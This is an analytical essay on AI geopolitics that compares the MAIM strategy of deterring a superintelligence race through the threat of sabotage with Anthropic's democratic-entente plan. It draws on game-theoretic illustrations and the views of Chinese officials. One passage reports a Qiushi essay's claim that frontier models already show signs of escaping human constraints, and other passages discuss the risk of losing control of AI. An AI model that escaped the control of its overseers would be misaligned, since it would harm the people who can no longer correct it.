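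Abecassis has some reason to doubt that sabotage can do more than delay a rival's AI project. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games he has seen, the United States and China regularly sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed both countries down without stopping either. He admits that this is a small sample. Delay is still useful to a state only months behind, which might use the time to catch up or negotiate.

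### Seeing a recursion in time

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is open to threats of force. Its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2023 that countries should be willing to bomb a data centre that broke an international moratorium. Abecassis objects to where MAIM puts the red line. If the line is a recursion, rivals respond at the last possible moment, and the recursion might finish before they notice it. AI may also take over research gradually, with no single step dramatic enough to justify an attack.

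Hendrycks and Khoja answer that, in most projections, a recursion would take months to years to produce superintelligence, which is "plenty of time to disrupt". If that proves wrong, they say, inspections could support earlier red lines with wider safety margins.

Months may be a short time to respond if a recursion fits years of progress into them. A government would spend some of that time detecting the recursion, arguing about it and trying the lower rungs of the escalation ladder. Escalating gradually makes MAIM safer but also less likely to work. Abecassis more or less recommends earlier red lines. He would draw them at advanced chipmaking or large concentrations of compute, which outsiders can monitor more easily, and he accepts that this would delay some of AI's benefits. His criticism of where MAIM draws its red line largely succeeds.

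Abecassis is less convincing when he calls the demand for inspections circular. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to use the threat of sabotage to obtain transparency, and he replies that states need transparency before they can make the threat. But espionage can provide some initial transparency, especially while company security is poor.

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), by Jason Ross Arnold, examines how good that start would be. Spies can count chips and data centres, but progress also depends on algorithms, which are much harder to see. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025 for this reason. Arnold also worries about false alarms. China might stockpile chips for a national cloud service, and Washington might mistake this for a race to superintelligence and attack. Each side could also decide to strike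 first because it fears that the other is about to. More spying would not necessarily ease these fears, because the information that reveals a rival's progress can also help a state copy it.

An essay from the Modern War Institute, at the US military academy at West Point, compares a recursion with the Soviet Union's secret first test of an atomic bomb. A recursion would leave nothing equivalent to the radioactive traces that American and British aircraft collected on paper filters after that test. Even with those traces, some senior American officials doubted that the bomb existed.

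Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility is dangerous but say that it comes from the race itself. Without MAIM, frightened states would still misjudge each other, and they would have no declared escalation ladder or inspections to help them. This is a fair answer to anyone who assumes that dropping MAIM would bring calm, but it does not show that MAIM would reduce mistaken attacks. Preparing officials for sabotage and making it more acceptable could lead to more attacks based on the same bad evidence. Whether it does depends on how soon inspections follow the threats, and Arnold himself thinks MAIM could work once states can observe each other better.

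### The nuclear comparison

Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made MAD stable and find that most are missing or doubtful in MAIM. A nuclear launch is unmistakable and comes from a known enemy, and retaliation is almost certain to succeed, but none of this is true of a maiming attack on an AI project. They also doubt that either country would gain a decisive lead, because the gap between them is narrow and because a rival could steal the leading model or protect its nuclear forces well enough to keep a deterrent.

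Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM, unlike MAD, does not depend on retaliation. A state disables a project because the project is dangerous, so it needs no surviving arsenal and does not have to work out who attacked it. They are right that several of the seven differences between MAIM and MAD therefore do not count against MAIM. But their reply also makes the comparison with MAD much less reassuring. Mazarr argues that the Cold War stayed cold because neither side could gain from striking first, whereas MAIM makes striking first the policy. The decades without nuclear war are evidence for MAD, but very little of that evidence applies to MAIM.

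Hendrycks and Khoja prefer a comparison with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme by pre-emption. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, while China and the United States both do, and Wildeford and Delaney's criticism is hardest to answer on this point. The American nuclear posture review of 2018 suggested that the United States might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China might therefore be too frightened to sabotage an American project. Hendrycks and Khoja's own argument supports this concern, because they cite a similar American warning as proof that a vague red line can deter.

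Delaney later estimated the probabilities in this argument. He gave a 70% chance that China would expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone built superintelligence, a 60% chance that China would then attack American AI projects, and a 60% chance that the United States would then back down. He multiplies these to get a chance of about 25% that MAIM slows AI by at least six months. But he counts China as having attacked only if its attacks cause a six-month delay, so the chance of that delay is 42% by his own figures, and 25% is the chance that the United States also backs down. Both figures leave out MAIM's main goal, a threat convincing enough that nobody has to attack.

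### A rival proposal from RAND

Mazarr wrote on the subject again after the September 2025 reply, still unpersuaded. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, earlier in some fields than in others, with no moment when one country could seize control. The greater danger would then be a series of separate harms, such as an engineered virus or an attack on a power grid, and bombing data centres would do little against those.

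His alternative, "Resilient Equilibrium", reverses MAIM on the main points. The United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI, watch each other closely and keep up with each other in research. They would also harden, hide and disperse their AI infrastructure, which under MAIM could look like preparation for a bid for dominance. Frelinger and Mueller's strategy also emphasizes resilience.

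Mazarr's plan is clearly better if progress is as gradual as he expects, because it avoids threatening war over a danger that never comes. But if recursive self-improvement puts one country far ahead in a few months, a promise not to interfere would protect that country just when its rivals had the most reason to stop it. Mazarr concedes that a single sharp threshold could change his conclusion. He does not explain how a government that had spent years hardening its data centres would convince a frightened rival that it was not close to one.

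### Whether Beijing sees the danger

MAIM assumes that the Chinese leadership will recognise a bid for superintelligence as a threat. Mazarr, writing before the autumn of 2026, found that most reports on official Chinese thinking described a gradual competition with no imminent moment of strategic defeat. Chinese policymakers were more concerned about losing control of AI. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported in September that they had been preparing for some of the risks that Anthropic's researchers were warning about.

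In November *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"), an essay signed Qingyuan in the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, went further. It says that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It warns that during an intelligence explosion, AI might develop goals that conflict with human expectations and even threaten human survival, and that no country could contain such risks alone. *Qiushi*'s website published the warning again on 27 November, so the editors probably had not overlooked it.

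The China specialist Matt Sheehan considers this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, according to jacquesthibs (2026) in *Trump on superintelligence*. Some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change in policy. Meanwhile, Chinese companies are talking openly about self-improving AI, and Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". That sounds close to the activity Hendrycks and Khoja would make a red line.

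The essay supports half of the MAIM argument. Qingyuan sees the danger of losing control, but does not describe a rival using superintelligence to cancel China's nuclear deterrent. Qingyuan criticizes the United States, without naming it, for export controls and exclusive clubs that bypass the United Nations. The proposed remedies include safety red lines, human control and cooperation that starts with less sensitive subjects such as disaster relief, but not sabotage or a slowdown. Qingyuan also asks countries to oppose anyone who puts their own security above that of others, a description that would fit a country carrying out a maiming attack.

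Public essays are a poor guide to what Chinese intelligence agencies are planning, because a government preparing covert sabotage is unlikely to disclose it in a theory journal. But deterrence requires each side to tell the other what it will not tolerate. The American and Chinese governments have a starting point for those talks. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026), from CISS, a research centre at Tsinghua University, records that their leaders agreed in May to open an official dialogue on AI. After meeting Xi Jinping in November, Donald Trump said that they had agreed on "joint guardrails". China's short account of the meeting gave few further details.

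## Whether a democratic lead would provoke the sabotage that MAIM predicts

In the better of Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028, American AI is one to two years ahead, and this "overwhelming AI advantage" deters aggression. Hendrycks and colleagues expect such an advantage to provoke sabotage because, they write, "superpowers will not accept a large disadvantage in AI capabilities" and would disable the project that threatened them.

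The two claims are about different times. An overwhelming American lead might well deter China from invading Taiwan, because China would expect to lose. But the lead would take time to build, and a rival that saw it coming would have the most reason to attack while it still could. Both predictions could therefore be right, Anthropic's for 2028 and that of Hendrycks and colleagues for 2027. In Anthropic's scenario, Beijing smuggles chips and hacks American networks on the way to 2028, but does not try to stop the leading AI projects.

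Some people in China already describe the gap in military terms. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find software flaws and combine them into attacks. One Chinese cybersecurity analyst compared China to someone sharpening swords while the other side had mounted an automatic Gatling gun. Anthropic quotes the remark to show that protecting the American lead is urgent, but a Chinese defence planner could also use it to argue for early sabotage.

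### Is the entente a bid for monopoly?

Hendrycks and colleagues reject the "monopoly strategy", in which a single project gains sole control of advanced AI. They mainly criticize a proposal for an American Manhattan Project from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. They imagine the government using emergency powers to send chips to a desert compound staffed by top researchers, many of them Chinese citizens. Satellites would easily spot the compound. China could then wait for American orders, wait for an American accident, or attack. They expect it to attack. In one outcome they consider, the United States keeps control of its AI and gains little, but Beijing still treats the attempt as a severe escalation.

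Amodei's plan differs from a Manhattan Project. The work would span many companies and data centres, so a single attack would achieve less. Countries that met the coalition's standards could join, and Amodei hopes the whole world eventually will. The coalition would also share the benefits of AI, which a Manhattan Project need not do.

But the objection to a monopoly is that everyone else's survival would depend on the winner's goodwill, and this holds with or without the desert compound and whatever the winner plans. Amodei's coalition would seek military superiority, deny chips to its adversaries, and "contain and outcompete" regimes committed to repression. Hendrycks and Khoja borrow Amodei's phrase "country of geniuses" to argue that a state could easily justify disrupting a rival's attempt to build an exclusive one, since the geniuses would be military geniuses.

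Private ownership may not reassure Beijing either. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, cite research on the Chinese military's reaction to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind system that mastered the board game Go. Chinese military researchers consistently treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power.

Sharing benefits therefore does not exempt the entente from the critique, though a small lead might. Hendrycks and colleagues want the West to stay at the forefront and to compete in chips and drones, so they cannot object to every advantage. They do not specify how large a "large disadvantage" is. Their critique probably does not apply to the entente while its lead is a few months, but does apply as the lead approaches Anthropic's target.

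| | Entente | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of chip controls | Keep China's AI behind the coalition's | Keep chips from terrorists and small pariah states |
| Security against rival states | Strong enough to resist major state hackers | Strong enough to stop terrorists, but not a superpower |
| Offer to the rival | A share of the benefits, and membership if it rejects AI-powered repression | Protection from a rival's monopoly, in return for restraint and transparency |
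| Intended end | A coalition led by democracies that ideally takes in the whole world | A slow recursion under joint supervision, with negotiated sharing of benefits |

Both plans end with shared benefits, but Amodei's coalition offers terms only after it has gained its lead. Under MAIM, states negotiate before anyone has superintelligence, when the weaker side can still refuse. China would prefer to bargain early, and an American president who expected to win might prefer to wait.

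### How quickly a lead could become alarming

Anthropic's target could produce the kind of gap that MAIM's supporters fear. Suppose AI makes research in the leading country three times faster, while the follower continues at today's pace. That would turn a one-year lead into a three-year gap, the size that Amodei compared to Marines facing swordsmen, and a two-year lead into a six-year gap.

A one-year lead would grow to two years after six months and three years after twelve. A rival that foresaw this would have reason to act near the start. With the recent average lead of seven months, research would have to go about five times faster to produce a three-year gap.

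It is less clear whether a rival would then attack. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, give several reasons to doubt that it would. Policymakers have no experience of superintelligence and may dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not work. They also find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power over an activity that looks harmless. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and they think an attack would be especially likely if the rival's AI was evidently going through an intelligence explosion.

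The nuclear precedents that Hendrycks and colleagues cite are weaker than they may look. Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, but neither attack happened. From 1945 to 1949 only the United States had atomic bombs, and the Soviet Union responded by stealing designs and building its own. It tolerated a very large disadvantage for those four years, but it had few ways to attack a laboratory in New Mexico, whereas hackers today can reach a data centre from another continent.

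A one-year lead alone therefore seems unlikely to provoke a missile strike on an American data centre. Covert sabotage is much more likely, because it is cheap and deniable. China could also pressure Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. Rendall and colleagues warn that an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to become a war. Export controls may add to that danger, since China loses less from a halt in Taiwanese production if it already cannot buy the best chips.

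### What the coalition's offer would have to be worth

Amodei would offer a frightened rival something better than resistance. A second illustration, with invented numbers, shows when that might work. Let *S* be the value to the rival of preserving the balance of power, and *s* the chance that sabotage preserves it. Let *b* be the value of the coalition's offer, and *t* the chance that the coalition honours it, assuming that a broken promise is worth nothing. Let *E* be the harm from escalation.

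If the rival holds back, it can expect *tb*. If it attacks, it pays *E*. It then gets *S* if the sabotage works and can still take the offer if it fails. Attacking is the better choice when:

*s*(*S* − *tb*) > *E*

Suppose *s* = 0.5, *S* = 100, *b* = 80 and *E* = 15. If the rival thinks the coalition is 90% likely to keep its word, the left side is 14, which is less than *E*, so the rival accepts the offer. If it thinks the chance is 50%, the left side is 30, so the rival sabotages. The break-even point is 87.5%, so Beijing would need a lot of trust in the coalition to accept.

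With these numbers, an offer worth less than 70 would fail even if the rival were certain of receiving it. Cures for cancer might be worth 70 to Chinese patients but much less to the Communist Party's leaders, who would decide whether to attack and would have to give up AI-powered repression to join.

The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner has proposed an offer that might suit those leaders better. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) quotes his plan to approach China once it was clear that the United States would win. America would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and promise not to interfere in China's affairs. This would raise *b*, but it would require giving up on spreading democracy to China. Aschenbrenner wanted a deal partly to avoid last-ditch attempts at sabotage, so at least one prominent advocate of winning the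 race also worries about the sabotage that MAIM predicts.

The coalition could also withdraw its offer from any state that attacked. The break-even point would then fall to about 44%, and the rival that put the chance at 50% would accept. But the coalition can punish only attacks it can trace. Training runs are unpredictable even without interference, as Hendrycks and colleagues note, and this helps saboteurs hide their attacks.

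Patell and Guest examine how the United States could make its promises more believable. Hendrycks and Khoja assert that states cannot trust a rival with superintelligence, and Patell and Guest criticise them for not considering whether the rival could earn that trust. They think doing so would be difficult, mainly because a penalty that looks large today might look trivial to a country that had gained a decisive advantage, and because its leaders could be replaced or change their minds once they could dominate everyone else. Public promises would help only a little, because American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the United States gained from it.

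The surest remedy would be for the United States to make itself unable to threaten another country's survival, but some ways of doing this depend on technology that does not exist yet. Patell and Guest are more hopeful about a rival that is unsure whether it faces such a threat, because it needs less reassurance. It may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, or that the United States would use one to destroy other states. It may also expect to catch up later.

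This is the best argument that a modest entente could avoid sabotage. In the illustration, such doubts lower *S*, because the rival has less to gain from an attack if the balance might survive anyway. At *S* = 70, even the rival that put the chance of a kept promise at 50% would gain nothing by attacking. But Chinese officials can also read what Amodei writes for Americans, so whenever he says that a three-year lead would be overwhelming, he raises *S* again.

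### Secure projects or vulnerable ones

The two strategies conflict most sharply over hardening AI companies against attack. Amodei wants the law to require strong protection for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Companies would have to test their defences with mock attacks and work with the government against "major threat actors".

Hendrycks and colleagues want AI companies' security to stop well-funded terrorists but not the best state hackers. They argue that keeping out a superpower could take years, would make escalation more likely, and would drive away Chinese citizens, who make up a double-digit percentage of researchers at most American AI companies. They suggest measuring deterrence by the number of critical "zero-days", software flaws unknown to the developer, that could maim a major AI project. Fixing those flaws would serve the entente strategy but weaken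 deterrence under MAIM.

The illustration shows why each side holds its view. Hardening lowers *s*, the chance that sabotage works. Once *s* falls to 0.15, the rival has no reason to attack, even if it expects nothing from the coalition. But *s* would stay high while the defences were being built, and a rival that expected *s* to fall would have a reason to attack early. Hendrycks and Khoja worry about this most for countries with weak AI programmes, such as Russia. Such countries might prefer preventive war if they lost hope of disrupting the leading projects or stealing the best models.

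Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, put most AI companies in 2025 at level two or three on a five-level security scale, and doubt that any quick fix could bring them to level four or five within a few months. But they suggest that a well-funded project might eventually use large numbers of AIs to fix its bugs, and that better surveillance might catch saboteurs. If sabotage and cyberattacks both stopped working, MAIM would depend entirely on the threat of missiles. A government that wrongly believed a data centre was training the most advanced AI yet might then risk nuclear war to destroy it.

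Some hardening will happen whatever strategists recommend. Anthropic reports that Firefox's developers, with access to Mythos Preview, fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. AI companies also have commercial reasons to fix their own software. Attackers can use such models too, so it is unclear whether attackers or defenders will gain more.

The entente's need for security may conflict less with MAIM's need for vulnerable targets when those targets are physical equipment rather than software. A company could guard its model weights closely and still rely on a power station and a cooling system that a rival could disable. The entente would get most of the protection from theft it needs, and MAIM would keep some of its targets. But the rival would also see much less of the project, so it would need inspections to know when to act.

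### Racing compared with deterrence

Direct comparisons of Amodei's plan with MAIM seem to be rare. Amadori and colleagues cite both in describing a single "dominance doctrine", the view that the first state to build sufficiently advanced AI will overpower the rest. This description fits the forecast that both plans share, but it obscures that they recommend opposite responses to it.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum compare racing with deterrence and cooperation, and count Amodei among the advocates of racing. A state that races, in their sense, tries above all to reach AGI before its competitors, avoids slowing itself down, and tries to slow everyone else. Amodei still wants to slow China, but since September 2026 he has also wanted American companies to slow down, so the label now fits him only in part.

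They begin with the view that the race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In that view, racing alone is worth 4 to a state, mutual restraint 3, a mutual race 2 and holding back alone 0. They then cut the value of a mutual race to 1 because it raises the risk of catastrophe, and the value of racing alone to 3 because a decisive advantage is harder to get than its advocates assume. With these new values, a state that expects its rival to hold back gains nothing by racing.

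The order of these numbers matters more than their size, and racing still ranks higher if the rival is certain to race (1 against 0). Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on whether a state should race in that case, because losing control of AI might be much worse than losing the race. They argue that no rival is certain to race, and that a state makes its rival less likely to race by holding back. This is plausible for China, which, according to Rendall and colleagues, does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. But American restraint alone would not be enough to test the argument, since China might hold back only because it lacks chips.

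Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think MAIM deserves further study because it could buy time for safety research. They add that it works only if the main governments already believe in it. A leader who did not expect sabotage would not be deterred, and might treat the first attack as the start of a war. Racing and MAIM both increase the risk of nuclear escalation, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cannot say which increases it more.

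Barnett and Scher (2025) rate the risks of four scenarios in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. Both work at MIRI, which favours an eventual halt to frontier AI development. Their "US National Project" scenario draws partly on Amodei, and their "Threat of Sabotage" scenario resembles MAIM. They rate the risk of war as high and the risk of misuse as low in both. They rate the risks of loss of control and of a lasting bad regime as high in the US National Project and medium in Threat of Sabotage. For a coordinated halt, they rate the risk of a lasting bad regime as medium and the other three risks as low.

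These ratings are judgements by Barnett and Scher, who want a halt and could be expected to rate it well. They also admit that they may have misrepresented other people's positions. The National Project is harsher than Amodei's plan, because the US government would seek unilateral control over AI development everywhere. The high rating for war in both scenarios is still striking, because the main argument for MAIM is that it would make conflict less likely than an open race would.

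A game-theoretic model gives Anthropic more support. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose between racing to superintelligence and pausing. When they are nearly level and fear losing more than catastrophe, both race, which fits Anthropic's warning about a neck-and-neck contest. When the gap is wider, under some conditions the leader pauses while the follower races to overtake it. A lead might therefore make the democracies more careful without making China more careful.

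A smaller prize for the winner also makes a mutual pause easier in the model, which supports sharing benefits, provided the follower believes the promise to share. But neither state in the model can sabotage the other, so the model doesn't test whether a lead would provoke an attack. Leonard Dung is an author of all three academic papers cited here that argue against racing, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between separate groups would be.

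### If algorithms matter more than chips

Both strategies assume that advanced AI depends heavily on compute. Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that most gains in AI capabilities had historically come from using more compute. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a correlation of over 95% between the compute used for a model and its performance on standard tests. But in December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, reported that algorithmic progress had driven most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. These two claims can both be true only if the main source of gains has changed from compute to algorithms, or if Anthropic and Kaplan measured progress differently.

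Kaplan's finding weakens the most direct argument for the entente's chip controls, because they can't stop a researcher from taking knowledge of a better training method abroad. Anthropic would presumably reply, as it did in May, that developers need chips to run the experiments that lead to better methods. Kaplan also still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Chip controls could therefore still slow China down, but the coalition would also have to keep its discoveries secret, which would require the kind of security against rival states that MAIM's supporters consider provocative.

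Algorithmic progress may weaken MAIM more, because a developer keeps its algorithms even if sabotage destroys its chips. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued in 2025 that deterrence could slow AI but not stop it for good, because better algorithms and hardware would eventually make giant data centres unnecessary. Hendrycks and colleagues suggested that AI inspectors could help when development needed less compute, but they placed that in "the far future". If algorithms are already the main source of progress, states may need those inspectors much sooner. A recursion would still need many chips to run its AI researchers, so attacks on data centres could slow it. But a rival could no longer assume that the largest data centre was the most dangerous.
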